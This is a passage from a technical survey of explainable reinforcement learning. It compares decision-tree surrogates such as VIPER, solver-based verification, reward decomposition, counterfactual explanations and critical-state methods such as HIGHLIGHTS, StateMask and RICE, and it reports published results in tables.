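| Bend above a cliff | 10 | Brake | 10 | 0 | 10 | 92% |

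Suppose the tree can have only one leaf, so it must take the same action everywhere. Trained without weights, it accelerates, which matches the network in 90 per cent of the records but sends the car over the cliff. Trained with weights, it brakes, which matches the network in only 10 per cent of the records, but the penalty for each mismatch is just 0.1. A tree with one test could get both states right, but real tasks have more states than a small tree can tell apart, and the weights steer the tree's errors towards harmless ones.

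Bastani and colleagues prove that how often a policy matches the best one can be a very poor guide to how much reward it earns. In their 30-step example, a policy that differs from the best one at a single step earns nothing, while one that differs at 29 steps earns more than 29 of the 30 available points.

The weights are less convincing for actor-critic networks. These have no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. But as the ice example showed, a high probability is not evidence that the choice matters much to the return, so these weights may be large in states where the choice has little effect.

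VIPER's main test was Atari Pong. The network, a DQN, played from the screen and won every game 21–0. The tree instead received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball and of the player's paddle. Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score (points won minus points lost):

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
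| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

In a toy version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Later work has not always found that the weights help. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the standard Atari version of Pong and found that trees of a given size performed about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest that the networks' Q-values may have been poor estimates, or that the weights may have mattered less for their trees, which used a different kind of test and a different size limit.

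*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams of agents, where one agent's good action may be useless unless the others do their part. In one game, two defenders must cover two targets at once. Running VIPER separately for each defender trains each tree as if the other defender will act as well as its network, even though a small tree will actually control it. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. It also discards training examples in which too few of the finished trees would be likely to act correctly, so that no tree wastes tests on joint actions that would fail anyway. With trees at most six levels deep, these teams coordinated better than teams of separately trained trees in three simulated games.

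### How a solver checks a tree

VIPER's first aim was verification, not readability. In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom of the screen where the paddle is not. The 31-node tree survived 50 test games of 250 steps, but the ball can start from infinitely many positions. A proof has to cover all of them, and it goes like this:

1. Divide the states into blocks in which the tree's action is fixed and the ball and paddle move in straight lines. Within a block, the next state is a linear function of the current one.
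2. Write these functions as constraints on 40 successive states. Even at the lowest speed allowed, the ball can travel down the screen and back up in that time.
3. State the claim to prove, which is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If this holds for every start, it holds again after each return, and the tree never loses.
4. Have a solver (a program called Z3) search for a starting state that meets the constraints and breaks the claim. If there is none, the claim is proved. If there is one, it is a game that the tree loses.

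Each of these checks took less than five seconds. Networks are harder to check because the work can grow exponentially with their size. Bastani and colleagues measured the difference on a simpler property, robustness, which is how far the features can shift before the action changes. For a tree, a program only has to find the nearest state that leads to a leaf with a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five random states in Atari Pong. On a network with the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds to produce an answer for four of the states, and did not produce one for the fifth after an hour. Robustness is also a much weaker property than never losing, since a tree that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust.

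The stronger kind of proof requires exact rules for how the world responds. Bastani and colleagues had no such rules for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they used simplified physics and checked only the first ten steps. Nobody has exact rules for how a patient responds to treatment, so a solver could prove that a tree never recommends a certain dose at a certain blood pressure, but not that its patients recover.

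### The game that the tree could lose

The solver found a losing start for the toy Pong tree that fifty perfect games had not revealed. When the ball began near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not lose from that start, although Bastani and colleagues cannot tell whether it loses from others.

They found two ways to repair the system. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in a region of states where the tree had been taking a clearly bad one. The other was to leave the tree unchanged and make the paddle one unit longer. After either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

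The purpose of the tree determines whether the original flaw was an error about the network or an error in play. If the tree is meant to explain the network, the flaw was an error about the network, because a reader would have concluded that the network loses a game it does not lose. Every disagreement between the tree and the network is an error by this standard, even one where the tree plays better. The repairs did not address this kind of error. The longer paddle did not change the tree's choices, and the researchers added the new test because its action was safe, not because the network would have taken it.

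If the tree replaces the network, its disagreements with the network matter only if they make it play badly. After the repairs, there was a proof that the tree played well, and nobody has such a proof for the network. The explanation also matches the policy exactly, because the tree that people read is the one that acts.

Combining the two uses is dangerous. A developer might keep using the network because it scores higher, but give a regulator the tree and its proof. The proof covers only the tree, so the network could still lose from a starting state that nobody has checked.

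### What fidelity measures

Researchers can measure fidelity as the proportion of tested states in which the tree and the network choose the same action, so the result depends on which states they test. Qian and colleagues train their trees only on states that the network visits, so that the trees describe what the network does. This makes sense for explaining the network but would be risky for replacing it, because a replacement has to cope with the results of its own mistakes. Fidelity also gives little weight to rare states, however important they are. The unweighted driving tree, for example, drove off a cliff despite a fidelity of 90 per cent. A gain in fidelity does not guarantee a gain in reward, or vice versa, although Saulières reports that MoËT, a later method that combines several trees, outperformed VIPER on both.

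A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still give a wrong explanation. Kohler and colleagues showed this, perhaps without intending to, when they imitated a policy whose reasoning was known: a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 units at about 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Their tree chose the same dose as the expert every time, and they present it as an interpretation of the expert's rule, but it uses different tests. It first checks whether "nitrogen" minus the number of days is below −17.5. If nitrogen means the amount applied so far, which fits the numbers, this condition is met on days 45 and 80, and the tree then uses the mass of the plants to choose between the second and third doses. In a season of very poor growth, it might therefore give 35 units on day 80, where the expert would give 54.

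Pong has a similar ambiguity. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.9 per cent, and one of the six tests in Kohler and colleagues' Pong tree used the opponent's paddle. This is only weak evidence that the network used it too, because a tree that used the ball instead would have had almost the same fidelity. Delfosse and colleagues had to hide the opponent's paddle to establish that networks depend on it.

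### Trees that people can read and edit

This sort of discovery is immediately useful when the tree itself chooses the agent's actions. Kohler and colleagues convert their trees into short Python programs that a person can edit. In the Pong program, they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height. The edited program played as well as the original, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

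According to its manual, players of the submarine game Seaquest should rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for bringing them to the surface. Adding one line to the readable policy, which sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. Making the same correction to a network would normally require a new reward and more training.

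These programs are far smaller than VIPER's trees, which have 769 and 9,757 nodes. A machine can check trees of that size, but a person can't take in a whole one. A person can still follow a single decision, because it uses only the tests along one branch. Kohler and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of readability separately, using computing time per action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and program size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole program. By these measures, single decisions were easier to follow in trees than in networks, but a small network could be easier to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

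Neither measure involves a human reader. In the 2024 study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated the Pong program as more interpretable and trustworthy than three rival methods, but their ratings don't measure whether they understood it.

A tree is also only as readable as its features. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, and a test such as "is pixel 3,012 brighter than 0.4?" is meaningless to a reader. Kohler and colleagues therefore took object positions from the console's memory. The choice of features limits what a tree can do. If the list leaves out the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, for example, no tree can learn to surface for air when the gauge is low.

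Their trees can also test the difference between two features, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this comparison with a long series of thresholds. In the Atari games they tested, such trees never came close to the networks' scores. When the trees could test differences, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of eight games.

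Large numbers of features remain an obstacle. In the 2025 comparison, the number of features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, and none of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, which has 180 features. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes VIPER on the same grounds and instead explains actions by comparison with typical examples. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) imitates a network with a linear policy instead of a tree and applies the method to financial trading.

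### Small trees without imitation

A small tree can't copy everything a complex policy does, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows that trying to do so can be wasteful. Its method, OMDT, searches directly for the tree with the highest return instead of imitating an existing policy. It describes the task as an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the tests in the tree, the actions at its leaves and how often each action occurs in each state. Given enough time, a solver can find the best tree and prove that no other tree of the same depth does better.

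They limited trees to three levels of tests, or at most eight leaves, and compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small tasks. VIPER had the exact optimal policy to imitate. The scores below are for four of the tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1:

| Task | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
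| XOR (a logic puzzle) | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Imitation can waste a small tree's leaves on situations the agent never reaches when it follows that tree. This happened in the frozen lake task, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. An agent following the optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy what the policy does there. But an agent following VIPER's tree never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used leaves only for places the agent visits when following OMDT's own tree.

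A serious drawback of OMDT is that it requires a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. It also becomes slow as tasks grow. Noughts and crosses, with 2,424 states, was too large for it to do well in two hours.

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, made the search much faster. In a model with 1.5 million states, they cut an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1 per cent of its performance. In a slippery maze, the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree four levels deep, but a tree with two levels averages only 13.3. The smaller tree is nearly as good a policy, but it would be a poor explanation of the best one because it moves in a different direction in several squares.

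Where no exact model exists, a tree can learn from reward by trial and error, as a network does. The difficulty is that a yes-or-no test has no slope for training to follow. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, solve this with SYMPOL, which uses hard tests to choose actions but treats them as smooth when it computes gradients. A neural network serves as the critic during training, and the finished policy does not need it. The trees had about 50 nodes on average, while trees made by imitating a network, with up to eight levels, had about 292. The average returns were:

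| Task | SYMPOL | Imitation tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

### The case for readable policies from the start

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that people should stop trying to explain black-box models where the stakes are high and use interpretable ones instead. Vos and Verwer cite her claim that explanations added afterwards cannot capture all of a network's complexity and so may mislead the people who rely on them. They also cite her claim that readable models do not always perform worse.

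The toy Pong counterexample and the fertiliser program both support the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on the task. Vos and Verwer's tiny trees came close to the optimal policy in 8 of their 13 tasks, but these were small worlds with known rules. In the table above, SYMPOL's trees did about as well as the network on three tasks and failed badly at landing a spacecraft.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report results for imitation trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On a version of lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and its network 149. But the trees scored lower than their networks on half-cheetah (5,023 against 8,898) and on a walking robot (1,815 against 3,917). The half-cheetah tree achieved only 56 per cent of its network's return, compared with 96 per cent for VIPER's tree in 2018. However, VIPER's network was much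 weaker, and the 2026 tree had the higher absolute return.

Even 1,024 leaves are too many to read, so Ringer and Tokic then prune their trees. Their method removes the nodes that the policy visits least, runs the policy again, and restores any node whose removal lowers the reward too much. Restoring nodes is necessary because some rarely visited ones are crucial, as with the bend above the cliff. For a lander with continuous controls, they cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average score fell from 237 to 206. Scores varied by about 90 points from one landing to the next, so it is uncertain how much pruning lowers the score.

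Anyone choosing a policy for a risky task therefore has to consider how much return a readable policy would lose on that task. A readable policy for a walking robot may lose half. Researchers have also built readable policies for treating hypotension (low blood pressure), but nobody can measure the loss there by simply running both the readable policy and the network on patients.

Marton and colleagues found a fault in a policy by reading it. They trained a SYMPOL tree in a small grid where the agent has to get past lava to a goal, which was always in the top right corner. The tree solved the grid every time, but it only followed the wall and avoided lava, with no test for the goal. It got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random places, and that one learned to look for the goal. Other kinds of policy failed in the same way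 when the grid changed, but with the tree, the researchers could see the fault before running a test. They recognised it as a fault because they knew what the agent was supposed to do, which the tree does not show.

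## Expected consequences, alternatives and decisive moments

A branch of a decision tree shows which tests led to an action, but not the action's likely consequences. An agent's Q-values estimate the total reward that will follow each action, but don't break it down. Researchers have split this total into parts, compared the futures that follow from different actions, and searched for the few moments that decide an episode's outcome.

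### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Many reward functions are sums. For example, the reward for agents that played the video game Dota 2 combined more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed showing the agent each kind of reward separately and training it to estimate one Q-value per kind. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

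Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the kinds of reward c

Take an invented spacecraft that is about to land and can either fire its engine or do nothing:

| Kind of reward | Fire the engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −5 | −18 | +13 |
| Fuel | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Landing | +20 | +22 | −2 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | +8 |

The agent fires because 12 is more than 4. The last column explains the choice. Firing uses fuel and slightly lowers the expected landing reward, but it greatly reduces the expected loss from a crash.

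With ten kinds of reward, the column is hard to understand at a glance. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined the minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two short lists. Let Δ_c be the difference for reward c.

- The first list holds the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages here add up to d = 3 + 2 = 5. Avoiding a crash is worth 13, so it is enough by itself.
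- The second list shows why the first cannot be any shorter. Remove the smallest advantage from the first list and call the sum of the rest v. The second list holds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds v. Here v is 0, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, which is fuel.

The full explanation is then that avoiding a crash outweighs the fuel used and everything else. In a less one-sided case, the differences might be +6, +4, +1, −5 and −3. The disadvantages total 8, so the first list needs both +6 and +4. Without the +4, the first list would total only 6. The −5 alone is not larger than 6 in size, so the second list needs both disadvantages. The explanation leaves out only the +1.

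### Parts that describe different futures

Each part of a Q-value depends on what the agent does next, so the parts make sense together only if they all assume the same future actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensured this by finding the next action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value, then moving every part towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). They proved that when the Q-values are stored in a table, the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy. They also built a version for deep Q-networks, which the proof does not cover.

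An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that part alone. In a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The parts showed that every move had about the same estimate for treasure, but the moves that kept the episode going also had an estimate for gold. Each estimate was calculated as if the agent would collect that reward next.

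Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that explanations from HRA can be misleading. They are poor forecasts here, since the agent never got the gold. But they faithfully explain the agent's mistake, because it chose its moves by adding up these estimates, and the inflated estimate for gold kept it at the wall.

The researchers then split the reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, into eight parts. Four were shaping rewards, small rewards for intermediate progress that designers add to speed up training. Agents trained with the researchers' method landed safely, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the explanations, even close to the ground. The researchers conclude that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the policy, which a designer who cares about safe landings would want to know. The pattern may have another cause. The Q-value of doing nothing assumes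 that the agent acts well from the next step on, and one idle moment may seldom cause a crash. The crash part of the Q-value would then be similar for doing nothing and for the action it is compared with, even if avoiding crashes had shaped the whole policy.

Splitting the reward also exposed a fault in training. An HRA lander had large positive estimates for a speed penalty, which can only be zero or negative. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. An ordinary Q-value, which combines all the rewards, would have hidden the error. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the same kind of diagnosis to actor-critic agents by splitting the critic's estimate, although the critic does not choose the actions.

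Reward decomposition requires a reward that divides into meaningful kinds and an agent trained to track each kind separately. It cannot be applied to an agent whose only reward is for a patient's survival.

### Splitting the Q-value by time

Even a single kind of reward can be split by when it is due. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. One leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the other passes four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split over the next five steps, they become:

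| Route | Now | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes for the coins only because they come sooner.

To produce such lists, the network outputs N + 1 numbers per action, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything later. Training moves the first number towards the reward just received, each of the following numbers towards the discounted number one place earlier in the next state's list, and the last towards the next state's final two numbers combined. Training only the total did not produce correct lists, as one would expect, since many lists have the same total. For long games, one number can cover several steps, so six numbers can cover the next thirty steps.

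Sometimes the lists also show how probable a reward is. If every reward is worth 1 point, a guaranteed reward two steps away appears as 0.90, so an entry of 0.45 at that step means a 50 per cent chance of receiving it. Towers and colleagues also combined the lists with Grad-CAM to show which parts of the screen matter for near rewards and which for distant ones.

They tested the method by training new networks to imitate trained Atari agents while learning the lists. The new agents came close to the original agents' scores in Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. But the lists describe the new agents, which, like a surrogate policy, may rely on different estimates from the originals even if they play equally well.

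*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits Q-values by kind and time at once. For the agent at the edge of the ice, whose slip penalty is 50, the result would be:

| Route and reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, opening the lock | +9.5 | | |
| Ice, slipping | −2.5 | | |
| Detour, opening the lock | 0 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Detour, slipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

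The detour loses 1.4 points through delay but avoids an expected loss of 2.5. The 2025 method can also predict events instead of rewards, such as a 5 per cent chance of slipping at step 1. This could be more useful to someone checking the decision, because if the penalty were mistakenly set to 5, the table would show only −0.25 for slipping, but the chance of a slip would still be 5 per cent.

### Comparing the agent's plan with another

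People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) calls the agent's behavior the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". It explains the agent's choice by comparing the likely consequences of each, in concepts the user already knows. For the ice agent, the comparison would be between three safe steps to the lock and one step with a one-in-twenty chance of a fall.

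The foil may be a single action or a whole plan, but a Q-value covers only a single action. Suppose a doctor asks why an agent recommends a vasopressor rather than fluids alone for the rest of the day. The Q-value for fluids assumes fluids now and the agent's choices afterwards, which might include the vasopressor at the next step. Answering the doctor's question requires predicting what would happen under a policy the agent never followed. This takes a simulator or a learned model of how one state leads to another, and the explanation can only be as accurate as that model.

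An agent can learn during training to predict the consequences of changing a single action. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), the agent learns its Q-values together with a forecast of the states that will follow each action. Subtracting the forecast for the second-best action from the forecast for the best one shows where the two futures differ. The forecasts can be checked because the forecast states and their rewards should together reproduce the Q-value. The method gave clear pictures for table-based agents in blackjack and in balancing a pole on a cart, and fuzzier ones for a DQN that drove a taxi around a grid. Towers and colleagues note that nobody has shown this kind of forecast to work in complex environments.

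*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares complete descriptions of a policy with contrastive explanations, which list only its differences from a policy the reader already knows. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. A reader of a contrastive explanation has to keep the other policy in mind, which takes effort.

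### Situations in which the agent would act differently

Another approach changes the agent's situation but not the agent. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as a minimally changed version of the current state in which the agent would choose another action. For the agent at the edge of the ice, one such state is the same grid with the detour two steps longer, where the agent would cross the ice.

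A program can try every small change in a grid, but not on an Atari screen, which allows far too many. The 2019 method therefore uses a generative network, which learns from examples to produce new images. The method shifts a compressed representation of the game until the agent's preferred action changes, and the network then draws a matching screen. For example, it can take a moment in Space Invaders when the agent would move and draw a similar one in which the agent would shoot. Gajcin and Dusparic describe this as the first method for generating counterfactual states for agents and say that few others exist. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, works with agents of any internal design.

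The network that draws the screen has learned what screens look like, but it is not constrained by the rules of the game, so it might draw half an enemy or a laser beam with no ship to fire it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) therefore tested whether the screens looked realistic and whether people with no training in machine learning could use them to identify a flawed agent. It concludes that the screens were useful. But a realistic screen may still show a position that no sequence of moves could produce. The agent might also respond to the drawn screen with neither its original action nor the intended alternative, which is easy to check by giving it the screen.

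A counterfactual patient could be impossible in the same way, with a mean blood pressure above the systolic pressure. Some possible patients would also be of little help to a doctor, because they differ from her patient in something she cannot change, such as age. If she learns that the agent would have withheld a drug from someone thirty years younger, she learns something about the policy but not what she could do for her patient.

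### Causal models of actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) explains an action by the chain of effects it sets off. A person first draws a graph showing which quantities in the environment affect which others. During the agent's training, a program fits equations that predict each quantity from its causes. Each combination of action and quantity has its own equation, so 10 actions and 8 quantities require 80.

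In an invented war game, each barracks supports five soldiers and each soldier destroys two enemy units. If an agent with one barracks builds another, the equations predict 10 soldiers and 20 destroyed units. If it builds a storehouse instead, they predict 5 and 10. The program finds the differences and fills in a sentence saying that the agent built a barracks because this leads to more soldiers and so to more destroyed units. In a study with 120 people, such explanations helped participants predict what an agent would do. Participants rated the explanations highly, but their trust did not increase significantly.

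The 2019 paper acknowledges that someone must supply the causal graph beforehand. If that person leaves out an effect, no explanation will mention it. The agent does not use the graph. The equations describe what building a barracks leads to in the game. That may be a good reason to build one, but the equations do not show that it influenced the network's choice. Such an explanation is closer to a justification, and its strength depends on how well the person understood the game.

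### Finding the decisive moments

An episode can last thousands of steps, and few of them are worth explaining. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a

For an agent that always takes the best action, this score equals VIPER's weight. HIGHLIGHTS records the agent's play and keeps short clips around the states with the highest scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, it reduced 50 games to five clips of 40 steps each. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, to avoid repeating similar clips. People who watched these summaries were better at choosing the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips.

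The score depends heavily on the worst action, even one that no agent would take. At the edge of the ice, the score is 8.1 − 7.0 = 1.1. If the agent could also jump into a pit for −50, the score would be 58.1, even though the choice between the ice and the detour would be the same. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem. They also suggest that a summary should show how often each situation occurs, since viewers may otherwise give too much weight to a rare event.

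HIGHLIGHTS needs the agent's Q-values, but in *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues set out to find decisive steps from recorded games alone. They train a model to predict a game's final result from its states and actions. The model's last layer is a weighted sum with one weight per time step, and these weights serve as importance scores. The model also accounts for similarities between steps and between whole games. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) applies a related idea to video. It trains a network to predict the return, then masks parts of the episode to see which ones affect the prediction.

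Using only recordings is an advantage where experiments are dangerous, but a step that predicts the result may not have caused it. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE picked out the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. A miss perfectly predicts the loss of a point, but the mistake that left the paddle in the wrong place may have come earlier.

### StateMask: which steps can be random?

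Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for causes by interfering with the agent. In Pong, the agent can move its paddle at random while the ball travels towards the opponent and still return the next shot. Random moves just before the ball arrives would probably lose the point. StateMask learns to tell such moments apart:

1. Freeze the agent to be explained.
2. Add a second network, the mask, which receives each state and outputs either 0 or 1.
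3. If the output is 0, carry out the agent's own action. If it is 1, carry out a random different action.
4. Train the mask to keep the average return as close as possible to that of the undisturbed agent, while still randomising some of the steps.
5. Take the probability of a 0 as the importance of the state.

The method needs to see the agent's chosen actions, but not its weights or Q-values. The mask must be trained in an environment where random actions do no harm, often for many steps. Training took 800 steps for balancing a pole and 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II.

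Across ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by between 0 and 14.98 per cent, with an average of 5.17 per cent. These differences are hard to interpret without the share of steps the mask randomised, because a mask that randomises no steps leaves the return unchanged. In five of the ten games, including the one with no difference, the training settings gave no bonus for randomising steps.

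A second test, which Guo and colleagues introduced with EDGE, is more informative. The tester takes the steps with the highest scores, say the top 10 per cent, and finds the longest unbroken run among them. She replays the recorded game up to that run, makes the agent act at random until the run ends, and then lets it finish the game normally. If the run has length l in a game of length L, and the result changes by d out of a possible d_max, the score is

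log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Researchers call this a fidelity score. A high score means that a short run had a large effect; it does not measure how closely a surrogate matches a network. Suppose that disrupting 10 steps out of 200 changes the result by half the possible amount. The score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or 2.3. If disrupting 40 steps changes the result by 80 per cent of the possible amount, the score is only log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.4.

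StateMask scored highest in all ten games. This is good evidence that it finds steps where random actions do damage, but it had an advantage over the other methods, since its training uses almost the same measure as the test. The researchers also tried to make agents lose by randomising their actions at the 10 per cent of steps that each method ranked highest. The agents' winning rates fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

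| Game | State value | Q-value gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 14.8 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 18.6 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

The state-value method picks the states with the highest V(s). The paper attributes this method to HIGHLIGHTS, among others, but HIGHLIGHTS uses the difference between Q-values, so this comparison does not test HIGHLIGHTS. A high V(s) means the agent's prospects are good, but its next choice may not matter. The Q-value gap method, which subtracts the average Q-value from the best one, is closer to HIGHLIGHTS. The differences between methods also shrink as the attack covers more steps. When 30 per cent of steps were random, the state-value method did as much damage as StateMask in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a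 game in which one simulated robot tries to run past another.

HIGHLIGHTS and StateMask can disagree because HIGHLIGHTS measures the loss from the worst action, and StateMask the loss from a typical wrong one. If an agent must choose among 20 doses, where 19 have a Q-value of 10 and one is fatal, at −50, the HIGHLIGHTS score is 60, which is very high. A random replacement for the agent's dose would be fatal only one time in 19, for an average loss of 3.2, so StateMask might rate the moment as routine, even though a doctor would probably want to see it. Cheng and colleagues also mention that a good decision and a bad one in the same game can cancel out, so that randomising both leaves the return unchanged and neither seems to matter.

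### Repairing an agent at its critical steps

If a method finds the steps where an agent loses, a developer can concentrate on those. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times, with random actions at the five consecutive steps that were most critical. When a replay ended in a win, they stored the actions in a table for the agent to use if it met the same states again. This raised winning rates by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in three games. StateMask tried the same repair in two of those games, using EDGE to choose the steps, and it made no difference.

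Their own repair restarts the game at the critical steps and continues training from there. The winning rate rose by 1.9 points in Pong and 2.4 in Connect 4. A year later, some of the same researchers reported that this repair can make an agent worse. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, attribute the damage to overfitting, since the agent practises only from critical states. RICE starts some training games from a critical state and the rest from the normal beginning, and adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. These are the average rewards on four tasks, where higher is better:

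| Task | Before repair | Critical starts only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,024 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

The fourth column is the important comparison because it uses the same training but picks restart states at random from the agent's own games. For the running robot, random states worked nearly as well, so the explanation contributed almost nothing. In driving and network defence, choosing critical states made a substantial difference. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a critical state may not be a useful place to practise, because the agent may already act correctly there.

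RICE also simplifies the training of the mask. It assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own, so masking cannot raise the return. RICE can then train the mask to maximise the return, with a small bonus for every random step. This simplification cut training time by 16.8 per cent. But the assumption is doubtful for a poor agent. If the agent's action in some state is worse than a random one, the mask will replace it and mark the state as unimportant, even though a developer would most want to find that state. In the 2023 work, a similar shortcut scored lower than StateMask on the fidelity test when the agents were only partly trained.

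The more recent *MAGIC-MASK* extends masks to several agents that learn together and share information about which states they have masked. All these repairs need a simulator, and restarting from a critical state needs one that can begin at any chosen point. A driving simulator can restart from the second before a collision, but this is impossible when treating real patients.

### When the estimates are wrong

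StateMask measures the return that an agent earns in a simulator. Reward decomposition, forecasts by time and HIGHLIGHTS instead rely on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. If an agent's Q-values wrongly imply that a cliff edge is safe, HIGHLIGHTS will give the edge a low score and leave it out of the summary. Amir and Amir suspect that this is why the summaries of their less-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, whose Q-values were less accurate, were less useful. They suggest combining the scores of several agents.

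A developer can spot some errors, such as a penalty with a positive value, without further experiments. Finding others requires comparing the estimates with what really happens. Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the true value of every part in their small grid. Their method's estimates ended up almost exactly right, while HRA's remained far off. In a larger simulator, a developer could run the lander a thousand times and compare the actual crashes with the crash estimates.

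That comparison is not available for an agent that learned from hospital records and recommends a treatment the doctors rarely gave. A DQN also tends to overestimate Q-values, because it learns from the highest estimate in the next state, which is often too high. If a rare treatment has a high Q-value for that reason, splitting the value by time might show a large benefit on the third day, and readers could not tell from the explanation that the benefit wasn't real.

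## Explanations written in words

Readers of a table of split Q-values have to work out what the numbers mean. A language model can turn the table into sentences, but it writes them after the other program has made its decision, so they had no part in that decision. They may still look just like the reasoning that a chatbot writes before it answers a question. When the agent is itself a language model that reasons in writing before it acts, its words feed into what it does next and may help to cause it.

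### A language model as narrator

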